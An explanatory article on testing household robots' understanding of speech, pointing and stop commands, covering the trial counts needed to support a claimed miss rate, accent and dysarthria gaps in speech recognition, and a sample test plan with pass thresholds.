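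Both scores average over every choice, including those where the robot would have asked, so testers should also check how often the robot is wrong when it acts without asking.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a robot misses a fraction *p* of stop signals and the trials are independent, the chance that it misses none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 trials, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A test with no missed stops in 300 trials therefore supports a miss rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. For any test with no missed stops, the upper limit on the miss rate at this confidence level is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

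To support a miss rate below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a miss. Someone shouting "stop" once a minute for eight hours a day would need about two months to complete them. If testers see one miss in 300 trials, they can claim only a rate below about 1.6%, instead of the 1% they could claim with no misses. To claim a rate below 1%, they would need about 470 trials with no more than one miss.

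The same arithmetic applies to the other measures. MIGU's accuracy of 83% on 100 scenes is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 74% to 89%. To support a claim of fewer than one dangerous false activation per 1,000 hours, a company needs about 3,000 hours of operation without one, which is 125 days of continuous running for one robot or 12.5 days for ten. If a robot acts without asking only when it is 99.8% sure, testers need about 1,500 such actions in a row without an error to confirm that figure.

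These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but 30 trials with the same person are not. Suppose a robot can't understand 10% of people. If testers choose ten people at random, there is a 35% chance that the robot can understand all ten, however many times each person speaks. Testers would need 29 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one person it can't understand.

AI agents without bodies are easier to test than robots because a developer can run many copies in a closed environment and try 30,000 stop commands overnight. But if every trial uses the same word during the same task, the results show little about whether the agent would stop when a frightened user types "no no cancel" while it is deleting files.

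### Who takes part in the tests

Many participants in robot studies are young. The NatSGLD dataset contains kitchen commands from nine men and nine women aged 18 to 31, none of whom had interacted with a robot before. They watched the simulated robot on a screen. Shrestha and colleagues then trained two language models to translate the commands into temporal logic.

| Model and input | Average overlap with the correct formula | Formulas equivalent to the correct one |
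|---|---|---|
| BART, speech only | 93% | 43% |
| BART, gestures only | 92% | 30% |
| BART, both | 94% | 59% |
| T5, both | 96% | 51% |

Combining speech and gesture clearly helped, but the overlap score barely shows the improvement. T5 also scores better on overlap, although it got fewer formulas right. A formula that turns on the wrong burner may share nearly all its parts with the correct one, so a high overlap doesn't mean the robot is safe. Requiring equivalence is stricter, but it penalises harmless and dangerous differences equally.

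*Embodied Referring Expression Comprehension in Human-Robot Interaction* (Islam, Gladstone and colleagues, December 2025) presents a larger dataset, Refer360. It contains recordings of 66 people, mostly students, with an average age of 27, describing and pointing at objects for a robot that a researcher steered remotely. About half of the 392 sessions took place in homes or outdoors, but 77% of the 13,990 interactions were recorded in the laboratory.

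Islam and colleagues trained several models to draw a box around the object each person meant. They counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 25% of the area the two covered together. The best model was correct in 37% of cases, and in 15% when the required overlap was 50%. These models are older than the VLMs in the newest robots, so the results are better evidence of how hard the task is than of what current systems can do. Nearly all the participants preferred to combine words with gestures, and nobody preferred gestures alone.

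Some developers test only on themselves. *Towards Senior-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a robot dog for older people that responds to hand and head gestures. The paper's author was the only tester, and the software recognised 24 of 25 gestures in bright light and 21 of 25 in dim light. Its true accuracy for the author in dim light could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 94%, and both results are little evidence of how well it would work for an 80-year-old with stiff fingers.

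### Differences between voices and hands

Speech recognisers work much better for some people than for others. Researchers usually measure their accuracy by *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent the systems handled worst. The average gap in word error rate ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese English.

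The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one set, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with a 2023 system than with the one released just before it. A robot maker that switches to a newer recogniser could therefore leave its robot barely able to recognise some customers' speech without noticing. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the system developers' technical reports specifically covered a range of accents.

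Other recent tests also found that speech recognition makes more errors with some accents than with others. In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), which covers 14 English accents, several systems had error rates more than 10 percentage points higher for their worst accent than for their best. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports an error rate of about 38% for two leading open models, compared with 2–3% on a standard test. If errors on each word were independent, a system would transcribe a five-word command correctly 86% of the time at an error rate of 3%, but only 9% of the time at 38%. Testers can't tell from these rates how often a robot would miss the word "stop", so they have to measure that directly.

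The differences are even larger for people with *dysarthria*, in which damage to the nervous system makes speech hard to control. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on recordings of eight people with cerebral palsy or motor neurone disease. For mild dysarthria, the leading services got 1–2% of words wrong. For severe dysarthria, every service got more than half wrong, even though the speakers wore a microphone close to their mouths. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few speakers, but the gap between mild and severe dysarthria is very large.

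Testing a system on people with mild dysarthria may not show how well it works for people with more severe dysarthria. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), which uses 11,218 recordings, found that performance fell most steeply between the second and third levels of severity. Training a recogniser on the person's own voice can help a lot. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026) reports error rates of 7.8% and 9.7% for a system adapted to one speaker. But someone has to collect the recordings, and the person's speech may change as an illness progresses. Reliable recognition matters for safety because some people with severe dysarthria also can't walk to a stop button.

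Pointing varies too, even in the same person. *Understanding Freehand Cursorless Pointing Variability and Its Impact on Selection Performance* (Whiffing, Langlotz and colleagues, 2025) recorded 23 people pointing at lights, accurately or casually, sometimes while naming the colours of words on a screen. People held the gesture for a median of 0.26 seconds when pointing casually, compared with 0.59 seconds when trying to be accurate. The typical error of the line from eye to fingertip rose only from 2.6° to 3.1°, but the spread between people more than doubled.

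Software that requires a steady hand can miss short gestures. MIGU needs the fingertip to be nearly still in three consecutive camera images. At ten images a second, a hold of 0.26 seconds would provide only two or three, so the system could miss some casual gestures. Whiffing and colleagues excluded people with movement-related conditions, who may find it hardest to keep a pointing hand steady.

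The choice of hand can also matter. *Evaluating Pointing Gestures for Target Selection in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sassali and Pieters, 2025) measured an average error of 3.0–3.3 cm on a tabletop with the right hand and 6.4–6.7 cm with the left, but its only tester was right-handed. *An Empirical Study on Pointing Gestures Used in Communication in Household Settings* (2025) examined the gestures of 15 people in detail. Nine mainly pointed with an index finger and six with the whole hand, and each person's style was fairly consistent. A robot that follows only the index finger could therefore work well for one member of a household and badly for another.

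### Hidden operators and willing volunteers

A Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden operator controls the robot, can show how people would direct a robot that understood them. To make the robot believable, Shrestha and colleagues showed participants a video of it working by itself, then let them practise with a robot that made no errors. The operator pressed silent rubber keys in a pocket while pretending to be busy. None of the 18 participants suspected that a person was controlling the robot.

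In a pilot for this study, the researchers played eight participants recordings of people talking, expecting the noise to make them gesture more. But the participants ignored the noise or waited for a quieter moment, and replaced speech with gestures only when the noise completely drowned out their voices. Someone designing a stop signal therefore shouldn't assume that a person standing by a noisy blender will raise a palm instead of shouting.

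A study with a hidden operator can't show how often a real recogniser mishears people or misses a stop, because a human interprets the commands. If the operator makes no mistakes, it also can't show whether people would notice one. Testers can check this by having the operator deliberately choose the wrong jar one time in ten and counting how many people stop the robot. They should also restrict the operator to what the robot's sensors record. Otherwise, the operator may pick up on a sigh or a shift in posture that the robot would miss.

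Trials of the real system with volunteers reveal recognition errors, but volunteers tend to face the robot, speak clearly and wait their turn. They also know that someone will ask them to stop it. At home, the same person might be frightened, have their hands full or be in the next room. Failing such a trial is therefore strong evidence against a robot, much stronger than passing is in its favour.

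Testers can make these trials more realistic by giving people something else to do, such as chopping vegetables, and having the robot head for a tower of plastic cups without warning. They can't put anyone in real danger, so they can't learn exactly how terrified people behave. Volunteers have little reason to trick the robot, so testers should have other people imitate the owner's voice, play recordings and give contradictory commands.

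### A test plan for a household robot

Suppose a company wants to sell a wheeled, one-armed robot that takes speech, pointing and gaze as input. It can fetch objects, carry pans and turn on the stove. People can stop it by voice, with a button on its body, or with a button they wear. The thresholds below are judgements about acceptable risk, not requirements from a standard, and the company should set them before testing.

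The company recruits 150 people in five groups of 30: people with accents that recognisers handle well, people with other accents, people with impaired speech, people over 70, and people with limited arm or hand movement. It excludes anyone whose recordings it used to develop the robot. Each person gives ten ordinary commands, ten risky ones and 16 spoken stop commands. The tests use dummy knives and a stove that doesn't heat up.

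| Test | Amount of testing | Requirement to pass | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commands | 300 per group | At least 90% right in every group | Accuracy above about 86% in each group |
| Risky commands | 1,500 in total | No risky action based on a misreading | Fewer than 0.2% harmful misreadings |
| False activations | 3,000 hours in homes, with the motors off | No risky activation, and at most one harmless one per ten hours | Fewer than one risky activation per 1,000 hours |
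| Onlookers' predictions | 200 staged misreadings | Onlookers spot at least 90% in time | A true rate above about 85% |
| Stop buttons | 30,000 presses by a machine | No misses | Fewer than one miss in 10,000 |
| Spoken stops | 480 per group | At most one missed or late stop per group | A miss rate below 1% in each group |
| Log | 300 staged actions | Investigators never blame the wrong person, and answer "unknown" at most 5% of the time | Fewer than 1% of actions blamed on the wrong person |

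A spoken stop counts as late if the robot travels more than half a metre after the person starts to speak. The plan allows one miss per group because allowing none would reject many good robots. A robot that misses one stop in 1,000 on average would fail a 300-trial test with no misses allowed about 26% of the time, but would fail the planned test only about 8% of the time. The 1% figure is slightly optimistic because each person contributes 16 trials.

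A machine pressing a stop button every ten seconds would finish 30,000 presses in about three and a half days. The company should spread the presses over several robots, in case one has an unusually reliable button. It also has to check that every participant can reach and press a button from where they normally sit or stand.

A robot that tracks people's gaze needs two extra tests. In the first, each person spends 20 minutes near the robot, cooking or reading a recipe aloud, and the robot fails if a glance alone ever makes it move. In the second, the company repeats the ordinary commands with eye tracking switched off. If accuracy doesn't fall, the company should remove the eye tracking.

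A missed button press should block the robot's release. A risky action based on a misreading should also block it until the company has found and fixed the cause. If onlookers can't spot mistakes in time, the company could slow the robot down or improve its display. The spoken stop will probably fail for people with severe dysarthria. The company could still sell them the robot, but it should supply a switch they can operate and tell them not to rely on their voice.

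A good average must not make up for a bad result in one group. If the robot missed 48 of 480 spoken stop commands in one group and none in the others, its overall miss rate would be 2%, even though it missed one in ten commands from that group.

If a robot fails, the company should fix it and test it on new people. It should repeat the stop tests after any update that changes how the robot recognises speech or predicts what people want, since Waymo's school-bus problem began with such an update. It should also publish the failed attempts. A robot that misses 1% of spoken stops has about a 5% chance of passing the test by luck with any one group, but about a 38% chance if the company can retry up to ten times and report only the pass.
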